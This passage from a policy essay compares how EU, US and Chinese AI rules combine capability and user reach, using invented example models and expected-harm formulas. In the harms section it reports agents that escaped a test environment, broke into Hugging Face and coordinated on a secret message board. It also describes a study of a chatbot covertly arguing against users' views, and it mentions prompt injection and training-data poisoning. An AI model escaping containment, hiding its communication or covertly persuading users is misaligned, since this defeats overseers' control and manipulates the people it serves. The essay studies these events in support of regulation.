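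Revenue is the worst measure overall because it depends on prices and business models. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI earns about $1 billion a year from advertising in ChatGPT and has more than a billion weekly users. That is roughly a dollar of advertising per user. The customer with 10,000 agents would pay $78 million a year, as much as advertisers pay for about 78 million users. Zalando's estimate of 30 million users has the same weakness, because it relied on other sellers' share of sales, which was not the same as the share of visitors who saw their goods.

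### Users compared with tonnes

Firms know roughly how many users they have without doing any research, just as they know how many tonnes they sell. But user numbers are harder to check. The Commission has had to use estimates from data firms, and in Telegram's case these couldn't separate the users who counted from those who didn't. User numbers also can't be added across firms the way tonnes can, because one person may use several hosts. Ten hosts with 9 million users each may have anywhere from 9 million to 90 million users between them.

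The tonnage on a site also limits how much an accident can release. A count of users sets no such limit, because one customer can run any number of agents. The number of tokens is the closer counterpart of tonnage in this respect, because it limits how much text, code or instructions a model can have produced. Token counts can also be added across hosts without double counting. But Japanese officials use emission factors to convert tonnes into an exposure estimate, and no such factors exist for tokens. Exposure per token also probably differs more between a spelling check and an article with 5 million readers than exposure per tonne does between paint and household cleaner.

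A user count is closer than tonnage to what toxicologists mean by exposure because it measures how many people come into contact with the product, although it omits the dose. For consumer chatbots, a regulator can therefore use it as tonnage is used under REACH, to decide whose product to examine first. The trigger would have to be low enough to allow for a year or so of growth before the duties apply. For models that work mostly as agents, or only inside the company that made them, the number of users is close to meaningless, and a regulator would need to ask hosts to include token counts in the same monthly report.

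## How existing AI rules combine capability and scale

Lawmakers already use measures of both capability and scale in AI rules, but none of the rules described here adds or multiplies the two. Instead, lawmakers have joined them with "and" or "or", or left officials to weigh them case by case. Two hypothetical models show how much this choice matters.

| | Popular chatbot model | Little-used frontier model |
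|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 8 × 10^24 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Abilities | Well behind the best models | Among the best |
| Registered end users in the EU | 60 million | 300 |
| Registered business users in the EU | 12,000 | 20 |
| Developer's yearly revenue | $900 million | $100 million |

The chatbot model resembles the mild irritant in every bottle of shampoo, and the frontier model resembles the nerve poison in a sealed flask.

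### The EU's two routes

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk has to evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. These duties come on top of those for all general-purpose models. The current wording, which the Commission publishes as the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, gives two routes into the class:

systemic-risk class = high-impact capabilities OR a Commission decision.

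High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The second route covers models that the Commission judges to have "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those in the first. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after a panel of independent scientists alerts it.

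Reach matters only in the second route, where the Commission must take into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act. Five describe the model itself: its number of parameters, training data, training compute, types of input and output, and results on capability tests. The sixth is whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, and the seventh is its number of registered end users.

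Under the annex, the Commission presumes a high market impact once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A business that registers but never sends a request also seems to count. This presumption settles only one of the annex's seven criteria, so it is not a second automatic trigger alongside the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The annex gives no weights for the criteria and sets no threshold for end users.

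The popular chatbot model therefore brings no extra duties unless the Commission acts. Its 12,000 business users meet the sixth criterion and its 60 million end users should count heavily toward the seventh, but the Commission may never receive these figures. Article 52, as reprinted in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks if its model meets the capability condition, but does not require it to report the model's reach.

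The frontier model enters the class even though it has only 300 users. Its provider can contest the presumption but has to argue from the model's capabilities, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), so having few users would probably not help. High compute therefore puts a model in the class regardless of scale, unless the provider rebuts the presumption, and scale can only move a model up.

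The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, although Article 51 requires the Commission to update it when necessary and Erben and colleagues had recommended 10^26. There seems to be no public record of the Commission putting a model in the class because of its reach.

### The tiers proposed in 2023

During the 2023 negotiations, when Spain was chairing the talks among EU governments, lawmakers nearly made reach an automatic trigger in its own right. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note of 17 October, suggested basic transparency duties for all foundation models (roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models) and added two further tiers.

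One tier was for "very capable" models. Officials would identify them by training compute, with the threshold set at the level expected of the best models of 2024 and 2025. The other tier was for general-purpose systems "used at scale". A system here is a finished product built on a model, such as a chatbot. It would enter this tier at 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. The note put both figures in square brackets to show that they were not yet settled. The 45 million figure matches the threshold in the Digital Services Act (DSA).

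Under the two limits, one business user counts as much as 4,500 end users. That ratio might be about right for a company that builds an app on the model, but it is far too high for an accountancy firm whose 20 staff use the model in their own work.

The duties were much the same in both tiers. Outside testers would regularly look for weaknesses, and the provider would have to assess and reduce the risks. The timing differed, because a developer can estimate a model's capability before release but only learns how many users it has afterwards. A provider could argue that its model was not very capable, or that its system did not pose the risks of wide adoption. Officials could extend the duties to some models and systems below the limits.

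The note suggested another measure of scale, the number of high-risk AI applications built on a model. Providers of such applications would have to name the underlying model when they registered. Unlike a count of users, this number would give some indication of what people use the model for.

Under this plan, the chatbot would have been in the scale tier and the frontier model in the capability tier. A popular chatbot built on a frontier model would have triggered both, the capability tier for the model and the scale tier for the product.

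France, Germany and several other governments opposed the tiers, as Agence Europe's *AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models* reported. Negotiators also disagreed about how to identify the most powerful models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*. On 28 November, the Council of the European Union circulated another note under the same title, this time with a single class:

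systemic-risk class = high-impact capabilities OR significant market impact through reach OR an official decision.

The November draft presumed that a model had high-impact capabilities above 10^26 FLOP and significant market impact at 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A provider had to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting either condition. Apart from official decisions, this is the maximum rule with only two grades, because the higher of the two inputs decides the result. Both invented models would have been in the class, with identical duties, unless a provider could show that its model exceptionally posed no systemic risk.

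The final law drops the reach trigger, puts the figure of 10,000 in the annex, and lowers the compute threshold by a factor of ten. The thresholds debated earlier had ranged from 10^21 to 10^26 FLOP, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the December 2023 political agreement.

| | October 2023 note | November 2023 draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability trigger | Compute expected of the best models of 2024 and 2025 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP |
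| Scale trigger | 10,000 business users or 45 million end users | 10,000 business users | None, but reach can count in a Commission decision |
| Result | Two separate tiers | One class | One class |
| Popular chatbot model | Scale tier | In the class | Outside, unless the Commission decides otherwise |
| Little-used frontier model | Capability tier | In the class | In the class |

### Whether reach is enough by itself

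The final Act contains two accounts of systemic risk that are hard to reconcile. Article 3(65) defines it as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, rights or society. Finally, it must be able to spread widely through the chain of firms that build on the models. As a rule, the definition is

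systemic risk = specific to high-impact capabilities AND (impact through reach OR impact through harm) AND able to spread.

The preamble to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act has a looser test than the definition. Under *Recital 111*, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". A model can therefore qualify through its reach without high capability, whereas under the definition reach matters only if the risk already comes from high capability. The chatbot model passes the preamble's test but seems to fail the definition.

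The case for following the definition is fairly strong. The definition is in the binding part of the Act, and the EU's highest court held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. Even the sentence in Recital 111 begins by attributing systemic risks to particularly high capabilities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) likewise describe these risks as specific to the most advanced models. The guidelines do not bind anyone outside the Commission, but the Commission plans to base its enforcement on them.

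Supporters of a reach test can also cite binding text, since Article 51 allows the Commission to act on "an impact" and Annex XIII requires it to consider the number of users. Röttger and colleagues conclude from such passages that taking reach into account is legally feasible.

The confusion appears to come from the November 2023 draft. Its clause on official decisions covered models with capabilities or impact equivalent to those "of points a) and b)", and point b) was market impact through reach. Lawmakers later deleted point b) and changed the cross-reference to point (a) alone, which mentions only capabilities. The word "impact" stayed in the clause, although point (a) contains no obvious impact to compare it with. The "or" in the preamble also matches the November draft and is probably left over from it.

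This history helps supporters of a reach test less than it might seem to, because lawmakers considered an automatic reach trigger and removed it. The November draft also already contained the contradiction, since it defined systemic risk by capability but put models in the systemic-risk class for reach alone.

The December 2023 agreement on the EU AI Act defined systemic risk as requiring both impact through reach and harmful effects, as *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* quotes it. The final version requires only one of the two.

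The same analysis identifies a problem with the word "specific". Most of the risks that OpenAI listed for GPT-4 in 2023 had already appeared in smaller models. If "specific" covers only risks that no model but the most advanced creates, political bias can never qualify, however many people use the model. If it covers any risk that high capability makes worse, bias in an unusually persuasive model might qualify.

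The most defensible reading is probably that reach can decide whether a model near the frontier is designated, but cannot justify designation by itself. In early 2025, for example, DeepSeek-V3 was below the compute threshold but scored higher than GPT-4o on Hobbhahn and colleagues' measure. With tens of millions of European users, it would have been a plausible candidate for designation. The developer of the popular chatbot model would have a much better chance of overturning a designation in court.

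### How the Commission could weigh reach

A study of disinformation during the war in Ukraine, published by the Commission in 2023 in connection with the DSA, offers one possible method for weighing the seven criteria. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the study combined how dangerous content was in its context with how large its audience was or how intensely that audience was exposed to it. The more dangerous the content, the smaller the audience it needed to count as a systemic risk.

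For AI models, with hazard *h* and reach *e*, such a rule would put a model in the class when

*e* ≥ *g*(*h*),

where the required reach *g* falls as hazard rises. The product rule is a special case. Since capability scores are not on a ratio scale, officials would do better to set a few steps by judgement. They might require no minimum number of users for the best models, 5 million for those just behind, and 50 million for the next group (invented figures). The analysis cautions that the study's measurement does not transfer directly to AI models, whose output, unlike posts on a platform, is not directly accessible to the public.

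Recital 111 leaves some room for a sliding rule, since it allows thresholds for high-impact capabilities to reflect how many users a model may affect. The Commission could try to lower the compute threshold to 5 × 10^24 FLOP for models with more than 45 million users, which would cover the popular chatbot model. The legal weakness is that the threshold creates a presumption about capability, and gaining users does not make a model more capable.

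Whatever method the Commission chose, it could only classify a model as having systemic risk or not. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, objects that the Act sorts AI systems into tiers but models into only these two groups, which abandons the principle that duties should be proportionate to risk. If the Commission designated the popular chatbot model as having systemic risk, its provider would have the same duties as the frontier model's provider.

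Some of those duties would fit badly. Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft of the code of practice, which sets out ways for providers to comply. The four types of risk it singled out all came from frontier capabilities, and its drafters had deliberately narrowed the list. The draft put discrimination and threats to democracy in a secondary list for providers to consider. Protecting a model's weights from theft does little about political bias, but providers also have to report on how they assess and reduce risk, and these reports could include tests for bias. Röttger and colleagues also expect that a reach criterion would burden more providers, require officials with a wider range of expertise and make the law more contentious where people see bias as a political question.

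Outside the AI Act, the EU also regulates by reach through the Digital Services Act (DSA), which uses a threshold of 45 million users to designate platforms and search engines. Because the two laws overlap, the December 2023 agreement presumes that a model built into a designated platform or search engine meets the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. In effect, the two laws together give the EU something close to the two tiers of October 2023.

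The popular chatbot may fall outside both laws if it never searches the web, because the Commission may be unable to treat it as a search engine and its model is below the AI Act's compute threshold. Carey describes a related gap, in which the Act recognises systemic risk in models, but the products where that risk becomes real may escape meaningful oversight unless they fall into one of its high-risk categories.

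### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It combines training compute with the revenue of the developer and its affiliates in the previous year.

| Training compute | Revenue up to $500 million | Revenue above $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^26 operations | No duties | No duties |
| Above 10^26 operations | Basic duties | Basic and additional duties |

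The basic duties include publishing information about a new model on release and reporting critical safety incidents to the state. The additional duties include publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of the developer's risk assessments. The additional duties follow an AND rule:

additional duties = compute above 10^26 AND revenue above $500 million.

The law does not cover the popular chatbot model. Its developer's revenue is well over the limit, but the revenue would matter only if the model had used more than 12 times as much training compute. The frontier model's developer has only the basic duties because it is small. In the EU, it would have the full set of duties for systemic risk for the same model.

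A company's revenue is a weak indicator of how many people use its model. For example, a large retailer that trained a frontier model only for its own warehouses would have all the duties, while a small laboratory whose free open-weight frontier model had 100 million users would have only the basic ones.

The revenue limit makes more sense as a measure of what a developer can afford, as with REACH's fee discounts for small firms. But in that case California's law does not account for exposure at all, the gap that the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had pointed out a few months before the law passed.

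The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 measured a developer's size by spending instead of revenue. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Such spending mostly tracks training compute, so this test added little to a compute threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the $500 million revenue threshold.

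US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Their bill also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, with no test of revenue or users, so it would have covered the frontier model but not the chatbot.

### China's five levels

Chinese standard-setters have come closest to grading capability and scale together. In September 2025, TC260, a committee that writes many of China's technical standards for AI, released its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Under the framework, regulators would grade an application's risks on five levels, based on its use scenario, level of intelligence and scale. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* translates the levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious.

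These inputs resemble those the EPA used for chemicals in 2012. Intelligence corresponds to hazard, scale to exposure, and the scenario to the type of use. But there is no formula for combining them. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call the grading system high-level and note that the framework is not binding. The framework leaves regulators in each sector to adapt the system.

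A regulator's rule for combining scores could easily decide the grade. Suppose a popular chatbot scores 2 out of 5 for scenario, 2 for intelligence and 5 for scale. A health regulator that took the maximum would put it at level 5, a financial regulator that took the average would put it at level 3, and one that took the minimum would put it at level 2.

Ten days after releasing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal grading standard, and it published a draft on 15 July 2026. According to China Briefing, a developer or operator first classifies an application by its scenario, its intelligence and its task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or controlling something autonomously. They then grade the application by the probability and severity of possible harms, again on five levels, and the strictest result applies. An appendix lists risks to computer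 systems, information and the physical world, along with cognitive and ethical risks.

In this account, task has taken the place of scale among the three factors. The rest of the method resembles the Japanese and Australian schemes for chemicals, which grade each kind of harm and then take the worst result. In symbols, the overall level is

*R* = max *M*(*p*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ),

where *p*ᵢ and *s*ᵢ are the probability and severity of risk *i*, and *M* is the rule that turns them into a level. As with any maximum, the levels need a shared scale, so someone has to decide how much damage to people's beliefs is as serious as a given physical accident.

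Scale could still affect the result through probability. Suppose a companion chatbot gives each user a 1 in 10 million chance of serious harm a year. With 60,000 users, the chance that at least one is seriously harmed in a year is about 0.6%. With 60 million users it is 99.8%, and about six people a year would be harmed. Assessors who estimate the probability for the whole application would give the popular version a much higher grade, while those who estimate it for each user would grade both versions the same. The standard could settle this by adding a sentence on which probability to estimate, which would probably help more than restoring scale to the list of factors.

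TC260 has time to add one, because the consultation runs until 13 September 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *China*. Such national standards are usually recommendations, though China Briefing notes that regulators often use them to judge whether companies comply with binding laws.

Chinese regulators have used user numbers more directly for human-like chatbots, which imitate a person's character and style of conversation. In a December 2025 draft of rules for these services, China's internet regulator required a safety assessment in several situations:

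assessment = human-like service AND (launch OR major change OR 1 million registered users OR 100,000 monthly users).

The regulator could also require an assessment where it saw other safety concerns. The rule's hazard input is the type of service, and training compute is not a factor. This suits harms such as emotional dependence, which a modest model can cause. If the popular chatbot played a companion and had a similar number of users in China, its provider would need an assessment at launch and again as it grew. A companion built on the frontier model would also need one at launch, but its 300 users would not trigger another.

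The limit of 100,000 monthly users is 1/450 of the DSA's, though the country has about three times the EU's population. Every provider must assess its service at launch, so the user limits mainly require a second assessment once there is evidence from real use. This is closer to a REACH tonnage band than anything in the EU or California laws, because a provider must learn more about the hazard as exposure grows.

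## Which rule fits which AI harms

China's user limits for companion chatbots suit harms that affect more people as a service grows, but other AI harms hardly depend on the number of users. One person with a capable enough model might cause a disaster, and so might a mediocre model that fails in many hospitals at once. The best way to combine capability and reach therefore depends on how a harm grows with scale.

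### Harms that add up over users

Suppose a model has *n* users, each has a chance *p* of being harmed in a year, and the average harm is *d*. The expected harm in a year is

*E* = *npd*.

Doubling the number of users doubles the total harm, and halving the harm per user cancels the increase. This favours a product rule whose hazard input is the harm per user, *pd*, rather than capability. Suppose an older model gives dangerously wrong medical advice to 1 user in 50,000 a year, and a more capable one does so to 1 in 200,000 (invented figures). With 40 million users each, the older model harms 800 people a year and the newer one 200. Multiplying reach by capability would rank the newer model as riskier.

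A more capable model may do more harm through persuasion. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. Two chatbots with equal reach could therefore have quite different effects on public opinion. A regulator who can't measure harm per user could use reach alone, but would be assuming that popular models do about the same harm per user.

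Röttger and colleagues make the fullest case for treating such harms separately. They define risks from reach as those that exist only when a particular model is widely used, such as the gradual shift in beliefs that a biased chatbot might cause. Their examples include a model that argues against AI regulation whenever someone asks about it and one that repeats gender stereotypes when it helps with stories, and neither has to be near the frontier of AI capability.

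They argue that these risks also arise differently from frontier risks, which are closely tied to deliberate misuse, whereas a biased model causes harm in ordinary use. Finding and reducing the two kinds of risk therefore takes different methods. They rate risks from reach as less severe because reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes".

The argument that the risks are distinct is strong. The claim about severity depends partly on Röttger and colleagues setting aside job losses and the use of models in critical settings such as hospitals and power grids. They infer from the wide use of models that the harm they study is almost certainly occurring already, but they don't measure anyone's beliefs.

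### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla did measure them in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). They built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The other participants had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

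When support for a payment of $1,500 a month was counted as a vote, the covert arguments moved opinion by 1 percentage point and the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect ran from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect may have been zero. On a finer scale built from three questions, the covert effect was small but statistically significant, at 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

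The finer result splits neatly into two factors. Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points, and the estimated effect on those people was 0.068 standard deviations:

0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.035.

The first factor was low even though Velez and colleagues chose a topic that could come up in many conversations. After five weeks few people had encountered it, so they added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Still, 40% of the group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. The second factor was low, probably because a passing remark persuades less than a sustained argument. Users whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for the argument heard it 2.4 times as often as users whose conversations offered the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

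These results support the formula but suggest a much smaller harm per user than ordinary persuasion tests do. A regulator who multiplied a chatbot's reach by its score in a test like the open conversation would have overstated the effect about tenfold here. Weekly surveys also showed no clear growth in the effect over time, which is evidence against the idea that influence builds up gradually.

A small effect can matter if enough people use the same chatbot. Suppose 40% of voters in a referendum use it, and it moves 1% of them from No to Yes. Then 0.4% of all votes switch, which would reverse a No win of less than 0.8 points. Velez and colleagues say that effects of this size could matter in a close election. But their chatbot argued against each user's own view, so it pushed people in both directions. A company that pushed everyone in one direction might get a different result.

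They also didn't test stereotypes, or a model that is slanted only when someone asks about a particular subject. In a side experiment closer to the second case, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to favour it. The chatbot moved participants' attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 of that remained three weeks later. The harm from a slanted model therefore seems to depend heavily on how often users raise the subject. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026. For political bias, the number of conversations about politics would be a better measure of exposure than the number of users.

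The experiment also suggests requiring regular outside audits of popular chatbots. Covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's replies, so auditors could send it the same questions at intervals and look for changes in its answers. These audits would be easy to require, but they would do nothing to stop someone from building a weapon.

### Harms that one user or one system can cause

Suppose each of *n* users has a chance *q* of causing a disaster with a model's help in a given year, and the disaster would cost *D*. If the chances are independent and we ignore the possibility of a second disaster, the expected harm is

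*E* = *D*[1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ],

which is close to *nqD* when *nq* is small. That is a product again, so it may seem that the same rule should apply. The difference is that *q* can jump when a model becomes able to provide help that its users could not get elsewhere.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the regulator tolerates an expected loss of $10 million a year and the disaster would cost $1 trillion. If *q* is 1 in a trillion, the model reaches the limit at 10 million users. If a more capable model raises *q* to 1 in 10 million, it reaches the limit at 100 users. That is too few for a regulator to wait for before acting, so this kind of harm favours an override that applies the strictest duties at a set level of capability. Scores from 1 to 4 can't represent a 100,000-fold increase in *q*, and adding or multiplying them would let a low reach score offset a high capability score.

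The formula also treats users as a random sample of the public. A group that wants a weapon will look for the most helpful model, however few other people use it. The part of exposure that still matters is who has access. A biology model that 300 vetted researchers can use is safer than one open to 300 anonymous customers, though both have the same number of users.

AI agents can also cause harm without any outside user. If a developer runs *a* tasks a year, and each has a chance *r* of leading to a disaster of the same size, the formula becomes

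*E* = *D*[1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ(1 − *r*)ᵃ].

The expected harm is above zero even when there are no users and *n* is zero. If each of 20,000 tasks has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster, the probability of at least one disaster is about 18%.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing model files. The Decoder reports that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype. People using GPT-5.6 Sol elsewhere had no part in the break-in, however many there were. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board while trying to do well on the test.

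A rule that took the minimum of capability and reach would have given the prototype the lowest grade. The incident is good evidence against assuming that few users means low risk, but we can't estimate *r* from a single case. The incident was also far less serious than the disasters in the formula.

Many agents were running at once, so deployment scale was not low either. The agents were also communicating, so the chances of harm from each task were not independent, although the formula assumes they are. Agents that share information may cause no trouble for a long time and then cause a lot together.

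### Harms that start with dependence

Some harms appear only when too many people or organisations rely on the same model. Suppose a share *s* of hospital admissions depends on one model, and staff and other systems could take over a share *b* if it failed. Let *f* be the yearly chance of failure and *L* the loss if all admissions stopped. Then

*E* = *fL* × max(0, *s* − *b*).

If *b* is 20%, a model that handles 20% of admissions or less causes no expected harm in this simple version. A model that handles 60% causes expected harm of 0.4*fL*. Two models that handle 30% each and fail independently cause only about 0.2*fL* in total, although just as many patients depend on AI.

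This favours a cut-off on dependence, whatever the model's capability. A band cliff is easier to defend here than under REACH, because the harm starts at a particular level. But *s* and *b* are hard to measure, and neither can be inferred from the number of users. For example, 10 million people who ask a chatbot for recipes can easily manage without it for a day, while 50 hospitals might not.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes how a shared failure might happen in an AI system that hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies use. Attackers could plant text on web pages to mislead agents that read them, or put malicious material in the training data that makes the model malfunction later. Systems across the economy could then fail, even if the model itself had no dangerous abilities. This scenario is hypothetical,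 but it explains why a capability test would not be enough.

Capability still has an indirect effect, because organisations are likely to give more work to a better model. They may also cut the staff who could take the work back, so *b* may fall as *s* rises.

### Four systems under three rules

The table uses four invented systems to show what happens when a regulator applies one rule to all these harms: a frontier model that its developer uses only internally, an older mass-market chatbot, a strong open-weight model whose reach is unknown, and a specialised biology model with a few hundred users. The biology model appears twice because it scores 1 on a test of general capability but 4 on a test of dangerous biological abilities.

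A sum of 2 or 3 is Low, 4 or 5 is Medium, and 6 or more is High. A maximum or minimum of 1 is Low, 2 or 3 is Medium, and 4 is High.

| System | Capability | Reach | Sum | Maximum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal frontier model | 4 | 1 | 5, Medium | 4, High | 1, Low |
| Older mass-market chatbot | 2 | 4 | 6, High | 4, High | 2, Medium |
| Strong open-weight model | 3 | 1 to 4 | 4 to 7, Medium or High | 3 or 4, Medium or High | 1 to 3, Low or Medium |
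| Biology model, general test | 1 | 1 | 2, Low | 1, Low | 1, Low |
| Biology model, biology test | 4 | 1 | 5, Medium | 4, High | 1, Low |

The sum and the minimum rank the chatbot above the internal model, and the maximum ties them. These rankings are reasonable if the regulator is worried about wrong medical advice, but not if it is worried about a major intrusion. Doubling the weight of capability in the sum would put the internal model first, 9 to 8, but it would do so for wrong medical advice as well.

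If the open-weight model's reach is 3, its rank relative to the internal model also depends on the rule. The sum ranks the open-weight model higher, by 6 to 5, because its wide use more than makes up for its lower capability. The maximum ranks the internal model higher, by 4 to 3, because only each model's higher score counts. The minimum ranks the open-weight model higher, by 3 to 1, because the internal model has almost no users.

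If nobody knows the open-weight model's reach, its sum could be anywhere from 4 to 7. A regulator who followed Japan's approach to missing hazard data would assume the worst and give the model the highest total in the table. A good reason to do so is that the developer can't recall published copies if the model becomes popular later. But the developer would then face stricter duties because of missing data it may be unable to supply. EPA's approach, which puts items with missing data in a separate group for investigation, seems fairer for a model whose tests show no serious danger.

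Under the maximum, the biology model's grade rises from Low to High entirely because of the choice of test. The minimum gives the model a Low grade on either test, which would be a serious mistake if one of its few users wanted to make a pathogen.

### One grade or separate triggers

One argument for a single grade is simplicity. A regulator with a small staff has to decide which models to examine first, and a single grade lets it compare a popular chatbot with a little-used frontier model. Developers have one level to plan for, and legislators can attach duties to it without writing a new test for each harm.

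One grade can also catch models that separate triggers would miss. Suppose each trigger applies at a score of 4. A model that scores 3 for capability and 3 for reach would trigger no extra duties, even though its sum of 6 equals the older chatbot's. It might be capable enough to help some criminals and popular enough for many of them to use it. A regulator could add a third trigger for such models, but three triggers would be less simple than two.

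Google (2023) raised a related objection in a position paper during the AI Act negotiations. It asked lawmakers to reject the tier for general-purpose systems used at scale, arguing that the tier overlapped with the rules for very capable models and would create legal uncertainty. Google had an obvious interest, since it had both advanced models and an enormous number of users. But the objection had some merit against the October 2023 plan, which attached much the same duties to both tiers. It is weaker if capability and scale trigger different duties, because a company that meets both triggers then has two different problems to deal with.

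| System | Duties if its reach is high | Duties if its capability is high |
|---|---|---|
| Internal frontier model | None | Containment of agents, protection of the weights |
| Older mass-market chatbot | Audits for bias and wrong advice | None |
| Strong open-weight model | The same audits, if its hosts have enough users in total | Tests before the developer publishes the weights |
| Biology model | None | Tests for biological dangers, checks on who has access |

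With one grade, the regulator would have to give every system graded High the same duties or decide separately which duties applied to each. The first option would make the chatbot's developer pay to protect an outdated model from theft. The second would in practice bring back separate triggers, but developers would be less certain of their duties.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends choosing a threshold to fit the policy's aim. A rule meant to spare start-ups could use revenue or headcount, a rule against misuse could use tests of the relevant abilities, and a rule about large-scale disruption could use a measure of impact. The report endorses an earlier conclusion that a single metric is "inadequate for governance" because AI systems differ too much in their risks.

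It also points out that a model's impact is unknown until people use it. This is a serious problem for a combined grade because every new model has a reach of zero at release. A grade that took the minimum of capability and reach would always start at its lowest level, and one that added them would start lower than it may soon become. Duties such as protecting the weights would come too late if they applied only once the model had users. The regulator could use a forecast of reach instead, but the developer would make that forecast.

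Separate triggers are also easier to update. In comments on a draft of the California report, the legal research institute LawAI said that some threshold is necessary but any threshold will eventually become obsolete. If a capability scale goes out of date, a combined grade will be wrong even for harms that depend only on reach. With separate triggers, the rules on bias and wrong advice would still work.

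A law can contain both kinds of trigger. In a draft statute by Ball, one of the two writers on entity-based regulation, the duties in one section depend on a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over the previous 12 months and counted across similar products and companies under common control. The same draft defines safety frameworks in which developers set capability thresholds for testing and for pausing training or deployment. A 12-month average responds slowly to growth, but the delay matters less for bias than it would for a dangerous new ability.

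Separate triggers therefore seem better for assigning duties. A combined score could still help inspectors decide whom to visit first, since an error would then lead to an unnecessary visit rather than change the developer's legal duties.

### Triggers based on impact or on the developer

Some researchers would give capability a much smaller role. In the last days of the AI Act negotiations, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published a proposal by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues for two tiers (Stanford CRFM, 2023). Developers would have disclosure duties for all foundation models. For models with a demonstrated impact on society, they would also have to undergo outside audits, search for weaknesses internally, strengthen security and report harmful events.

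Stanford CRFM suggested seven ways to estimate a model's impact, including its paying customers, its queries, the applications built on it, and the combined users of those applications. Another is the number of high-risk areas, such as employment or education, in which those applications operate, which comes closer to measuring dependence than any user count does. To help track open models, application developers would declare which models they rely on, much as scientific papers cite earlier work. These declarations would also help track chatbots and apps that reach millions of people through one API account.

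The proposal works well for harms that accumulate across users or begin with dependence on AI, because regulators can often act while these harms are still growing. It works poorly for weapons and computer intrusions, because the first demonstrated impact could be the disaster regulators want to prevent. Bommasani and colleagues offered the proposal as a political compromise rather than an ideal law, and allowed for other measures if nobody could measure impact well enough in time.

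Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the trigger on the developer. In their example, the rules would cover a company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or planned to in the current one. The rules would apply to all of its risky activities, including internal use, security and the supervision of staff.

Their best argument concerns risks that come from several models together. A developer might have a powerful agent that lacks information about dangerous biology and a much weaker model that has it. Neither might seem very dangerous alone, but the agent could use the weaker model's information. Grading each model separately would miss this risk, whichever rule the regulator used. The July break-in also fits their approach, since it depended on how OpenAI ran and contained its agents as well as on what the models could do.

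The California report questions triggers based on the developer. It cites DeepSeek as evidence that a small company can build an influential and potentially risky model, and warns that general measures of company size may cover large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test mostly avoids covering those firms, because it counts only spending on advanced AI. But it can still miss risky models from small developers, since a small laboratory could build the biology model in the four-system example for far less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that their approach should be the only one.

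An entity-based trigger would work best alongside a capability trigger for individual models. The entity-based trigger would cover what large developers do internally, and the capability trigger would cover a dangerous model from a company too small to meet the spending test. Neither would cover a chatbot with modest capabilities and 60 million users whose developer spends little on research, so harms such as wrong medical advice would still need a trigger based on the number of users.

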